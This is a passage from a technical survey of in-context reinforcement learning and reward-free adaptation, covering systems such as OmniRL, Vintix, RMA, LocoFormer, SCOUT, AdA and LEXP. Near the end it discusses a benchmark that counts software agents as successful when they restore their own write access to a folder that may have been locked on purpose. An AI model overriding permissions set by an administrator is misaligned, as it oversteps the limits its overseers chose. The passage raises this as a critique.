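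The goal stays the same here, so training can store it in the weights, and the agent only has to learn from its context how the actions work. DPT still received rewards in its context, so it is unclear whether it needed them. The change is also easy to detect, because trying each action once shows what it does.

### Random transitions as well as random rewards

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) built AnyMDP, a task generator that randomizes both the transitions and the rewards. It makes valuable states exponentially harder to reach by chance, so an agent acting at random rarely solves a task.

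The agent OmniRL combines features of the two prediction methods. Seven kinds of policy, from random-like to optimal, generate long histories, and at each step the agent learns to predict what the optimal policy would have done. The training data contain about 6 billion steps from environments with 16 to 128 states and 5 actions. The table compares OmniRL, with fixed weights, with Q-learning, a classic algorithm that learns each task from scratch. A score of 0% matches random behaviour and 100% matches the optimal policy. The table also shows how many steps of experience each method needed to come within 1% of its own best score.

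| New environment | OmniRL | Steps | Q-learning | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyMDP, 16 states | 95.3% | 2,000 | 92.0% | 297,000 |
| AnyMDP, 64 states | 91.3% | 7,700 | 83.7% | 1.1 million |
| AnyMDP, 128 states | 80.2% | 36,300 | 73.2% | 1.8 million |
| Frozen Lake, firm footing | 99.8% | 300 | 95.3% | 23,600 |
| Frozen Lake, slippery | 79.5% | 7,700 | 96% | 208,000 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 | 91.8% | 34,000 | 99.7% | 426,000 |
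| Pendulum, gravity 9.8 | 73.4% | 33,000 | 90.2% | 2.0 million |

Frozen Lake is a small grid game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, and Pendulum is a balancing task that the researchers divided into 60 discrete states. Neither appeared in training. OmniRL needed far less experience than Q-learning in every case, but it scored lower on the slippery lake and both pendulums. The two lakes have the same goal but different dynamics, so the gap between 99.8% and 79.5% reflects the harder dynamics. OmniRL's performance also depended on how the researchers shaped the rewards in these tasks. Because AnyMDP randomizes transitions and rewards together, scores on it don't measure how well the agent would handle a change in only one.

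Training on more tasks made the model much better at using its context on unseen tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the amount of data constant at 128,000 histories but drew them from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different tasks. They measured how much a growing context reduced the model's prediction loss. On unseen tasks, the best reductions were 18%, 38%, 84% and at least 85%, respectively. On familiar tasks, even the model trained on 100 tasks achieved a reduction of more than 81%.

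One proposed explanation is that a model trained on few tasks memorizes them and uses the context to recognize which one it is in. This is fast but fails on new tasks. With many training tasks, memorizing becomes impractical and the model has to learn from the context, which takes longer. On familiar tasks, the model trained on 100 tasks needed under 1,000 steps to cut its loss by 80%, while the model trained on 128,000 tasks needed 5,200 steps. An agent that adapts within a few steps may therefore only be recognizing a task from its training.

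### Simulated robots and machines

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) applied algorithm distillation to 87 tasks in four domains, including simulated walking robots and robot arms. Collecting real learning histories for so many tasks would have been slow, so they generated artificial ones by replacing a trained demonstrator's actions with random noise, then gradually reducing the noise until only the demonstrator's behaviour remained. This makes improvement over episodes harder to interpret, because the noise fades on a fixed schedule regardless of the rewards. A model trained on these histories could learn to reproduce part of the improvement without responding to rewards.

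Vintix adapted to moderate changes in dynamics. When the researchers changed gravity by 10% or made the surrounding medium more viscous, it still came close to the demonstrator's score, although it took more episodes. It mostly failed on new tasks. It reached 47% of the expert score at unlocking a door with a robot arm and 31% at opening one with two robot hands. It did no better than random behaviour at picking objects from a bin and worse than random at handling a kettle.

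The successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), switches to the DPT recipe and predicts a demonstrator's action from an unordered set of transitions. It has 928 million weights and was trained on 209 tasks in ten domains. The table gives its scores on held-out tasks when it started with an empty context. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the demonstrator.

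| Domain | What was new | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and reaching robots (MuJoCo) | Gravity and viscosity | 1.0 on ten tasks, 0.8 on one |
| Industrial machine control | Operating settings beyond the training range | 1.0 on all five |
| Driving | Road layouts | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Heating and cooling of buildings | Weather | 0.9 or more on seven of eleven; lowest −0.1 |
| Energy use in homes | Months of the year | 0.8 on all four |
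| Aircraft, cables and wave equations | The system to control | 1.0, 1.0 and −4.5 |
| 2D physics puzzles | The puzzle | 1.0 on one, 0 to 0.4 on five |
| Humanoid movement | The pose or movement wanted | 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | The manipulation task | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0 |
| Two robot hands | The manipulation task | 0.3, 0.1, −1.0 and −1.3 |

Vintix II could not attempt a fifth held-out task in the two-handed domain, passing an object between hands. The model uses separate input and output layers for each format of observations and actions, and no training task had the same format as this one.

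The model handled new physical conditions much better than new tasks. In the humanoid domain, the body and physics stay the same and only the task changes, yet no score exceeds 0.2. The comparison is uneven because a 10% change in gravity is small and 12 humanoid tasks give the model little to learn from. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting what they know but poor at exploring. Expert demonstrations in the context raised three of the five robot-arm scores to 0.9 or more and left the other two at zero.

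The high scores under altered physics are also weaker evidence of adaptation than they appear. Polubarov and colleagues report that on the standard versions of the MuJoCo tasks, the model performed close to the demonstrator's level from the first episode. A policy that good may tolerate slightly different gravity without using its context at all, so the scores do not show whether the model adapted or was already robust.

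The demonstrators' results fall under the altered physics, from 1,000 to 222 on the inverted pendulum and from about 6,400 to 5,000 on the four-legged ant. This suggests the researchers ran the original demonstrators in the new conditions without re-optimizing them. If so, a score of 1.0 means Vintix II matched a demonstrator that had not adapted, and a policy re-optimized for the new physics might have scored higher.

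## Can an agent adjust to new dynamics without seeing a reward?

The in-context learners described so far all receive rewards as they act, but they may not need rewards when only the dynamics change. Suppose the delivery robot tries the failing bridge and doesn't get across. Its record then shows the action "cross" followed by an unchanged position. This is the only evidence about the bridge, because the reward for that step is −1, the same as for a successful crossing.

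Rewards still matter during training. In the RL² example, where one bridge in five was sound, using the bridge until it first failed earned more over ten deliveries than always taking the detour. The robot needs rewards to learn this rule, but can then follow it using only a memory of positions and actions.

The same reasoning applies more generally. Let P(T) be the share of training environments with transition function T. After a history of states and actions, the probability of each T is proportional to

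P(T) × Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the product runs over the steps so far. The reward function does not appear, because it is the same in every environment. If it also depends only on things the agent observes, then seeing the rewards would add no information. Training can therefore fix the objective in the weights, and the history has to reveal only the dynamics.

### A robot hand with a memory

In an early example, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a block to a target orientation. They used domain randomization, which randomly varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. The block's size and mass, the friction and the strength of the motors differed between episodes but stayed fixed within each one, so a recurrent network could use the first few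 seconds of an episode to infer, for example, the block's mass.

The training reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. The policy received as input only the positions of the fingertips and the block and the rotation still needed, not the reward.

On the physical hand, the policy with memory achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two versions without memory. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and the researchers tested the versions at different times on hardware that often broke. In a simulator without randomization, policies with and without memory did equally well, which suggests that memory helped because the dynamics varied. The researchers could also use the network's hidden state after five seconds of simulated handling to predict,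 with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested more directly whether such a policy learns about the dynamics as it acts. Their training program automatically widened the range of physical parameters as the policy improved. The policy's input again included the goal but no reward. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand repeatedly flipped the cube to bring a different face to the top. The first flip was the slowest, and the average time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds.

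Part of that improvement could have come from the cube settling into a better position. The researchers therefore erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip and left everything else unchanged. Flips immediately slowed and then sped up again, so the policy had been using information from its history. Changing the physical parameters had a similar effect, with more failures. When the researchers disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The hand never did quite as well as one that had started with a broken joint, possibly because the policy's memory still held information about the intact hand.

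The task remained hard even when the policy adapted to the dynamics. On the physical hand, the best policy succeeded in only two of ten trials on a sequence as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube.

### Estimating hidden physical parameters

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to identify the dynamics for a four-legged walking robot, whereas the hand's training did not specify what its memory should store.

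They began with a simulator in which 17 physical factors were available to the controller: the mass and position of a payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses these factors, e, into eight numbers, z. The base policy π uses z along with the robot's current state x and its previous action:

zₜ = μ(eₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to contain whatever about the physics affects how the robot should move.

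A real robot has no direct access to e. The researchers therefore trained an adaptation module, φ, to estimate z from the previous 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, aₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on a slippery floor or under a heavy load. The simulator supplies the correct z, so the module can learn by reducing the squared error of its estimate. During training, the robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the data include stumbles as well as good walking. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the weights stay fixed.

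Kumar and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation, changing the physical parameters at random about once a second.

| Controller | Success |
|---|---|
| One robust policy with no estimate of the physics | 62.4% |
| Base policy with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Policy that uses estimates of the 17 factors themselves | 56.5% |
| Policy whose eight numbers are re-tuned from trial runs | 41.7% |
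| RMA | 73.5% |
| Base policy given the correct eight numbers | 76.2% |

RMA came within 3 points of a policy with perfect information. It beat the robust policy by 11 points, which shows how much identifying the dynamics helped. Estimating all 17 factors worked less well, perhaps because different factors can affect the robot's movement in the same way. RMA's module does not need to distinguish between causes that call for the same response. The re-tuned policy did worst because the physics changed faster than it could adapt.

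On a real oily surface, the robot succeeded in 90% of runs. In one analysed run, the module's estimate shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the floor remained slippery. Computing the training reward there would have required extra measurements, because it includes forward speed and the forces on the feet, which the policy does not receive.

### LocoFormer: learning from earlier falls

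A robot can detect a slippery floor from half a second of history, but it needs longer to identify an unfamiliar body. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, also notes that a single vector limits how much a robot can store about its recent experience. The alternative is to keep the raw history in the context.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) describes a transformer that adjusts to new dynamics without seeing a reward. It was trained on about 100,000 robots whose bodies were assembled by a program from random parameters. The robots had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and varied in their joints, mass, centre of mass and motor control. None was a copy of a commercial robot. This broad training follows earlier work such as AdA, an agent that learned to adapt by training on a vast range of simulated tasks.

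The policy chooses each action from past states and actions, π_θ(aₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ), with no rewards and no description of the body. During training, it makes several attempts, called trials, with the same robot, and its memory carries over from one to the next. The objective is

J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where i numbers the trials, t counts the steps within a trial and Hᵢ₋₁ is the total number of steps in earlier trials. This is essentially the RL² objective, but the rewards are no longer part of the policy's input. A fall lowers the total, but the policy can recover some of the loss if it uses the fall to walk better in the next trial. In practice, the researchers gave the robot a random amount of time for as many trials as it could fit in, followed by a final trial.

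The reward R favours staying upright and matching a commanded speed and direction, and it penalizes high torque and abrupt movement. The policy learned in training which movements tend to prevent a fall, so it doesn't need a negative reward for falling at deployment.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots not used in its training, with rough ground and varied physics. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures progress towards a random goal. The table also shows results for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

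| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of adaptation | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer given the robot's body parameters | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Expert trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer nearly matched the experts, each of which needed its own round of training. The policy given body parameters scored lower, but this may be because it could look back only 64 steps, or a little over a second. The recurrent network's result shows that having a memory is not enough if the network can't learn to use it.

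The initial score is already high, which leaves little room for improvement, and some of it may reflect robustness rather than inference. A harder test gives better evidence of adaptation. When the researchers doubled the range of physical variation used in training, robots that had more time to adapt beforehand stayed upright longer.

The researchers also altered real robots, using the same fixed weights throughout:

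- **Locked knee:** A four-legged robot tipped forward when one knee locked, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds.
- **Locked wheels:** A wheeled robot switched to walking when its wheels locked, and returned to rolling when they were released.
- **Stilts:** A robot on stilts took a few unsteady steps and then walked stably.
- **No ankle motor:** A robot walking on two legs fell in its first trial but walked stably by the third.

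These are individual demonstrations without success rates. Three-legged robots and stilts of that length were outside the training range. The wheeled robot shows most clearly what comes from the history and what comes from training. The robot could tell from its history that the wheels worked again, but nothing in that history made rolling preferable to walking. It learned that preference in training, where the reward penalized effort.

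### Learning from the outcome of an action

An outcome can be more informative than a reward. If a robot lifts an unevenly weighted bar at the wrong point, a low reward shows only that the lift failed, while the bar's tilt shows which side is heavier and roughly where to grip next.

In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) built this kind of feedback into a method called SCOUT. A vector q, the "belief", represents hidden properties such as the bar's centre of mass. It feeds into both a policy, which chooses an action, and a dynamics model f, which predicts the result. After the robot acts, SCOUT adjusts q to reduce the average error over past attempts:

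L(q) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ f(q, aₜ, oₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are the observations before and after action aₜ, T is the number of attempts, and E compresses the observed outcome into a short vector. SCOUT fits the definition of in-context adaptation because the network weights stay frozen, although it does run a small optimization at deployment to improve predictions, without using a reward.

The table shows the average number of attempts before success on five simulated tasks. One comparison policy has no memory of past attempts, and the other reads the history directly without optimizing q.

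| Task | No memory | Reads history | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick with unknown friction | 6.39 | 3.92 | 3.37 |
| Push an uneven bar | 7.95 | 4.65 | 4.14 |
| Pick up an uneven bar | 4.96 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Open a box | 2.41 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Turn a tap | 2.22 | 1.61 | 1.54 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the policy its history. Optimizing q helped much more on doors that looked the same but opened in different ways, where histories ran to 20 steps. SCOUT opened 97% of these doors, compared with 68% for the policy that read its history directly. A belief formed on one door also worked on a different-looking door that opened the same way, so q stored something about the dynamics.

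SCOUT also worked on a real robot after training only in simulation. It needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up an uneven bar, compared with 3.3 without adaptation, and 2.9 attempts to push one, compared with 5.6. It did less well when hidden properties were outside its training ranges. In simulation, it then needed 4.6 attempts to pick up a bar, only slightly fewer than the policy without memory, which had trained on the full range.

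### What the history cannot reveal

Most of these agents depend on a hand-designed reward. RMA's reward has ten terms, each with its own weight. When Kumar and colleagues applied the full penalties from the start of training, the robot learned to stand still, so they started with small penalties and increased them gradually. If the designers choose the wrong reward, an agent that reads only states and actions cannot detect the mistake.

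It also cannot learn that its goal has changed, as in the example of the moved delivery point. Similarly, the owner of a wheeled robot might decide that the wheels damage the floor and that the robot should walk instead. The record of the robot's movements would not include this decision, so the robot would keep rolling.

Designers can allow for some changes of goal by making the goal an input. OpenAI's robot hand accepts a new target orientation for the block after every success, but only because its training covered such targets. It has no input for how gently to turn the block.

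A different method keeps the training reward in a more explicit form. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) save the critic, a network that learned during training to estimate future reward. When a walking robot meets new conditions, they adjust the policy's weights to raise the critic's estimates. This method also needs no rewards at deployment, but it isn't in-context adaptation because the weights change. The critic learned under the old dynamics, so its estimates can be overconfident under new ones, and the researchers had to add a safeguard against this.

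### Could demonstrations replace the training reward?

SCOUT's policy learned without a reward even in training. It imitated correct actions, which the researchers obtained from a simulator that exposed the hidden properties. Demonstrations can therefore specify the goal in place of a reward, but ordinary recordings of an expert who knows the hidden properties can teach a policy to draw wrong conclusions from its own history.

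Suppose again that half the bridges work half the time and the other half work one time in ten, and that the demonstrator knows which kind she faces. She keeps trying at the better bridges and takes the detour at the worse ones, so every attempt to cross in her recordings is at a better bridge. A clone that reads the whole history can learn to treat an attempt as proof of a better bridge. When that clone acts alone, it has to guess at first. If it tries to cross, it treats its own attempt as proof that the bridge is a better one, and it keeps trying however often it fails.

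*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this error self-delusion. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) demonstrates it on a bandit problem, where the expert knows the best arm and the clone tends to repeat whichever arm it happened to pick. A simpler cause can produce similar behaviour. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains that an expert's successive actions are often alike, so a clone can predict them well by repeating the last one. It proposes making the policy ignore its previous action, but an agent has to compare its actions with their results to identify the dynamics.

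A better remedy for self-delusion, which engineers also use against drift, is to have the demonstrator label the situations that the robot itself reaches. Her knowledge of the bridge then affects only her answers, not the robot's attempts. After a failed crossing, she therefore answers "turn back" with a frequency that matches the true probability that the bridge is the worse kind, as with DPT's labels. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove that methods that train on the learner's own behaviour handle such problems better than methods that use only fixed recordings. On several control tasks, the recording-only methods did worse with access to the history than without it.

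Demonstrations can replace the reward if they cover varied dynamics and show the right response to the learner's own mistakes. Recordings of someone still learning the dynamics could also work, for the same reason that learning histories work in algorithm distillation.

Current robot policies pretrained largely on demonstrations often fail when the physics changes. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested five such policies in simulation under eleven hidden changes, such as a heavy load, a weakened joint or a delayed controller. The policies succeeded in 27.8% of attempts on average. The researchers then added a separate module without changing the policies' weights. The module uses a model of the original robot to estimate which commands would have produced the observed movement. If that estimate is half the command actually sent, the module infers that the robot is responding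 at half strength and scales up the next commands. Average success rose to 62.9%, with no rewards at deployment.

This repair assumes that the policy's plan is still right and only its execution is wrong. That is often true when a motor is weak, but at the failing bridge the robot needs a different route.

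## What if the agent knows its goal but not how the world works?

Suppose the delivery robot receives an address with every parcel. When a customer moves, someone enters the new address and the robot goes there without a search. It still has to find out for itself that the bridge is failing. Researchers call its policy goal-conditioned, because it chooses actions from a goal g as well as from the history hₜ:

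π_θ(aₜ | g, hₜ)

During training the reward depends on g, so the network learns what each goal means, and one set of weights can serve many goals.

### AdA and a world with hidden rules

The founding example is AdA (short for "adaptive agent"), which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained at DeepMind and described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment of coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls. Each task combines a world (the terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and a set of rules). The goal is a condition such as "hold a black cube", and the agent earns reward on every frame in which the condition is true.

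The production rules are part of the dynamics. Each has a trigger and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. In training tasks, the agent typically has to trigger a chain of up to four rules to create the objects needed for the goal. Other rules are dead ends that use up necessary objects, so an agent that tries everything can make the goal unreachable until the world resets.

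A task can show its rules to the agent or hide them in three ways:

- **The whole rule:** the agent knows that a rule exists, but not what triggers it or what it produces.
- **An object:** a particular object is masked wherever it appears in the rules. Masked objects carry numbers, so the agent can tell them apart.
- **The relation:** the agent knows which objects matter, but not whether they have to touch, be near each other or meet some other condition.

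In one test task, AdA must hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the ingredients. AdA tries combinations and, if it reaches a dead end, remembers this when the world resets. Four other tasks share the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules and differ only in what the rules do. They look identical at the start, so AdA can tell them apart only through experience, as with the sound and failing bridges.

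### How AdA learned to experiment

AdA's training follows RL², a method for meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn. The agent gets one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next.

That memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal activations from earlier steps and reuses them. It reaches back about 1,800 steps, or six full-length attempts. A plain recurrent network of the same size did much worse, but letting it look up its earlier activations removed most of the difference.

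Training also needed a curriculum. XLand 2.0 allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The researchers generated 25 billion of them in advance, but most were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Their method keeps the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of future reward are most wrong in its last attempt. The agent is still exploring in early attempts, so errors there are normal, but errors in the last attempt suggest that it has more to learn. This worked far better than choosing tasks at random. For the first 4 billion steps, AdA also imitated a smaller agent trained earlier. Without this help, a network with 265 million transformer weights did worse than one with 23 million.

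At each step AdA receives the following inputs:

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| Camera | A first-person colour image of 72 × 96 pixels |
| Hand | Whether it holds an object, how far away the object is and how much force the agent exerts |
| Last action | Ten numbers |
| Goal | Six numbers: whether the condition is negated, the relation, and the shape and colour of two objects; plus a table that never changes, left over from an earlier version |
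| Production rules | Up to 16 rules, with special codes for hidden parts |
| Previous reward | The same number in three separate entries, two of them left over from the earlier version |
| Attempts remaining | A count up to five and a flag for more than five |
| Time | Time left in this attempt, time until the last attempt, and the lengths of the next and last attempts |

### What AdA achieved

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. They scored its last attempt at each task against the best result from a copy of AdA trained further on the test tasks. That extra training adjusted the copy's weights to the true rewards and dynamics, so the score is a rough comparison with re-optimization. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks, and going from one attempt to two helped most. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only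 for single attempts.

The researchers also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose with the number of attempts at least as steeply as people's did. The absolute scores are harder to compare because players complained of lag. People could solve one task that AdA could not, in which the player has to use a third object to push together two objects that break if touched. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training.

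Several things made AdA adapt better:

| What the researchers varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million weights | Larger was better, especially with many attempts; for equal total computation, about 57 million was best |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, even when a shorter memory could hold every attempt |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | More was better, especially for the larger of two models |
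| Variety of worlds | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | In the room, models above 42 million weights got worse; with varied worlds, scores rose to at least 75 million |
| Attempts per task in training | Up to 6 or up to 24 | With 6, improvement stopped after 13 attempts; with 24 and a longer memory, it continued for over 30 minutes |

One result counts against the idea that AdA plans its experiments. AdA earned the same score on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight, although its inputs included the number of attempts. An ideal learner with eight attempts might sometimes give up early reward to gain information. Bauer and colleagues suggest that their tasks may not call for this, or that training discouraged it by discounting later rewards.

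### Did AdA need to see its rewards?

AdA received both the goal and the previous reward, so its success doesn't show that it needed the reward. Bauer and colleagues compared memories, curricula, model sizes and training sets, but didn't test a version without the reward input.

Whether the reward gives the agent new information probably depends on the task. If the goal is to hold a black cube, the agent can see the cube in its hand, so the reward adds nothing. If the goal is for no yellow sphere to have a clear line of sight to a black one, the agent can't watch all the spheres at once, and the reward may be its only sign of success.

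AdA receives the goal as an input, but it had to learn from its training rewards that meeting the goal sooner is better, because the six numbers specify only a condition. It can also fail to pursue the goal it receives. In two otherwise identical tasks, the goal was a black cube on the left in one and a yellow cube on the right in the other. AdA tended to head for the black cube even when the goal was the yellow one, perhaps because it had learned in training to prefer black cubes or going left. Re-optimizing for the stated goal should remove such a preference.

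### A robot that takes instructions in plain language

AdA's goals have to fit a formal language with four relations and their negations. General-purpose models accept ordinary language, and some can now control robots. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. Their method, LEXP, keeps the weights fixed and changes only the context cₜ:

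aₜ ~ π_θ(· | cₜ), where cₜ = C(l, oₜ, Hₜ, fₜ)

Here l is the instruction, oₜ the current camera images and robot measurements, Hₜ the record of earlier actions and their results, and fₜ a short piece of advice. The function C combines them into one input.

Separate calls to a model produce the advice. A planner divides the task into steps and judges from the images which step the robot has reached. An experience module then compares the robot's recent actions with the plan, writes the advice and stores lessons for later attempts. Each lesson includes the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it and what remains uncertain.

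The feedback consists of measurements, images and advice that a model writes from them. The context contains no reward. People judged whether each trial succeeded, but only for the evaluation.

The 12 tasks included picking up a key, standing a bottle upright, moving bread with tongs, folding a towel and searching drawers. Each version had three trials per task, with at most 100 decisions per trial.

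| Version | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra without memory | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a record of its actions and their results | 19 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra with LEXP | 23 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the record | 11 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the record | 0 of 36 |

Most of the improvement came from the plain record. LEXP's further gain of four trials could easily be due to chance. On three of the tasks, the full method succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, compared with 4 without the planner and 3 without stored lessons. In the tongs task, a lesson helped the robot check its view sooner. On its first attempt, it took 333 seconds to start adjusting its view so that the tips were visible, but on the next two it began a similar check after 88 and 83 seconds.

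The experiment shows that a model can learn how an unfamiliar robot and unfamiliar objects respond. The dynamics did not change partway through, so it did not test the slightly different ability to recover when a familiar method stops working.

*SEEK* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in simulation, but its system receives the benchmark's score and a success signal after every attempt. The system saves programs that worked and the measured effect of each action. Over ten attempts, this knowledge raised its average score on 42 tasks from 27.0 to 54.4. With GPT-6.2 Astra on 34 of the tasks, the system reached 80.1 after five attempts, while the model acting directly scored 49.6. These results don't show that an instruction alone is enough, because the system also learned from rewards.

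### The same instruction in a changed environment

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation in Russell's argument. The researchers tested software agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each task has an instruction, an environment and an automatic grader. The researchers took a successful run, identified something it relied on, such as permission to write to a folder, and changed the environment so that this no longer held. They left the instruction and the grader unchanged, and kept a changed task only if the original solution failed and another one worked.

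| Test set | Seven models, original | Seven models, changed | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

So an agent can know its goal and still fail when the environment changes. On the first test set, adding a description of the change to the instruction, without advice on how to respond, recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change while working, and the rest from failing to cope with it even when it was known.

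The models often noticed that something was wrong but did not always change their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok in only 47%. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to build the changed tasks and dropped any that it never solved. The study predates tests of the GPT-6 models on these tasks.

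Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 11% of the changed tasks after ordinary training and 30% after the same amount of training with changed environments mixed in.

Puzzles with a stated goal and hidden rules make it possible to test an agent's knowledge of the dynamics separately from its ability to use that knowledge. In *Witness* (2026), telling Claude Opus 5 the rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8, so its main difficulty was discovering them. A much smaller model gained only 2.1 points from the same information because it could not turn the rules into good actions.

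Strong models sometimes have this second problem too. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. In another, Opus 5 worked out which hotel rooms were unsafe for which guests, but filled the safe rooms carelessly and had none left for a later guest. The agents see a final score after each game, so the games don't test adaptation without reward, but they do show the value of a record of earlier games. With complete records, Opus 5's score rose by 11.4 points between early and late attempts, while without them it fell by 5.1.

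A model's priors can also hinder adaptation, because the model needs more evidence to learn dynamics that contradict them. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover altered scientific laws. On one set, letting GPT-6 Astra choose its own experiments raised its success rate only from 9.7% to 16.7%. Familiar games are easier. In *Gym-V* (2026), a short history was almost as useful as the written rules in 2048 and Frozen Lake. It was less useful in Sokoban, where a box pushed into the wrong place may be stuck there.

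### What an instruction leaves unsaid

An explicit goal, such as "Deliver the parcel to this address", can do much of what Russell, and Ng and Russell, wanted from an inferred reward, because it stays the same when the dynamics change. It also cannot contain a hidden bonus for crossing the bridge, as an inferred reward can.

But it also contains less than a reward function. On the failing bridge, the parcel arrives whether the robot keeps trying to cross, as the clone does, or takes the detour. If the instruction adds "as quickly as possible", the robot should take the detour, which is correct. But on a sound bridge with a toll of 7, the same instruction sends the robot across, although the detour earns more. With a toll of 5, crossing would earn 11 and be the right choice. To decide, the robot has to know how many steps a toll is worth, which the instruction doesn't specify.

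The tasks that Zeng and colleagues used have gaps of a more everyday kind. Their criteria for success include requirements that the instructions never mention:

| Instruction | Unstated requirement |
|---|---|
| "Pick up the chip." | The potato chip must not break |
| "Pick up the ball." | The dish that holds the ball must stay on the table |
| "Find the drawer with the sticker. Open each drawer at most once." | The other drawers must be shut again |
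| "Sort the items on the table into the appropriate containers." | Waste paper goes in the bin and a pump bottle in the basket |

A general-purpose model can often fill these gaps from what it has learned about people. Pretraining on human writing does some of the task inference that IRL does from demonstrations, although it produces no separate reward function to inspect or re-optimize. The model can also infer the task wrongly. In one run without LEXP's advice, it first assigned the bottle to the bin and later dropped the paper in the basket. Physical feedback cannot correct this kind of mistake, because nothing physically goes wrong when paper is dropped in a basket instead of a bin.

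An agent can discover an unstated goal by experiment if the environment signals success. *Schema* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra doing this in games that hide both their rules and the conditions for winning. Most household tasks don't signal success.

Changed dynamics can also raise questions that nobody considered when writing the instruction. In the example of the folder that no longer accepts files, Singh and colleagues count the agent as having adapted successfully if it restores its own write access and finishes the task. That is sensible if the folder was locked by accident, but not if an administrator locked it on purpose. The instruction doesn't cover this, and the grader checks only the outcome. A reward inferred from recordings of people working while the folder was open wouldn't cover it either.

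## Can a demonstration in the context take the place of a reward?

An instruction to deliver quickly doesn't specify how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a toll, but a demonstrator's choices can show this. If she crosses the bridge when the toll is 5 but takes a detour of six extra steps when it is 7, avoiding those steps is worth between 5 and 7 to her. A robot that has watched both deliveries can cross when the toll is 3 without being told how to weigh tolls against steps.

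In-context imitation gives the robot such recordings as input and leaves its weights alone:

π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, D)

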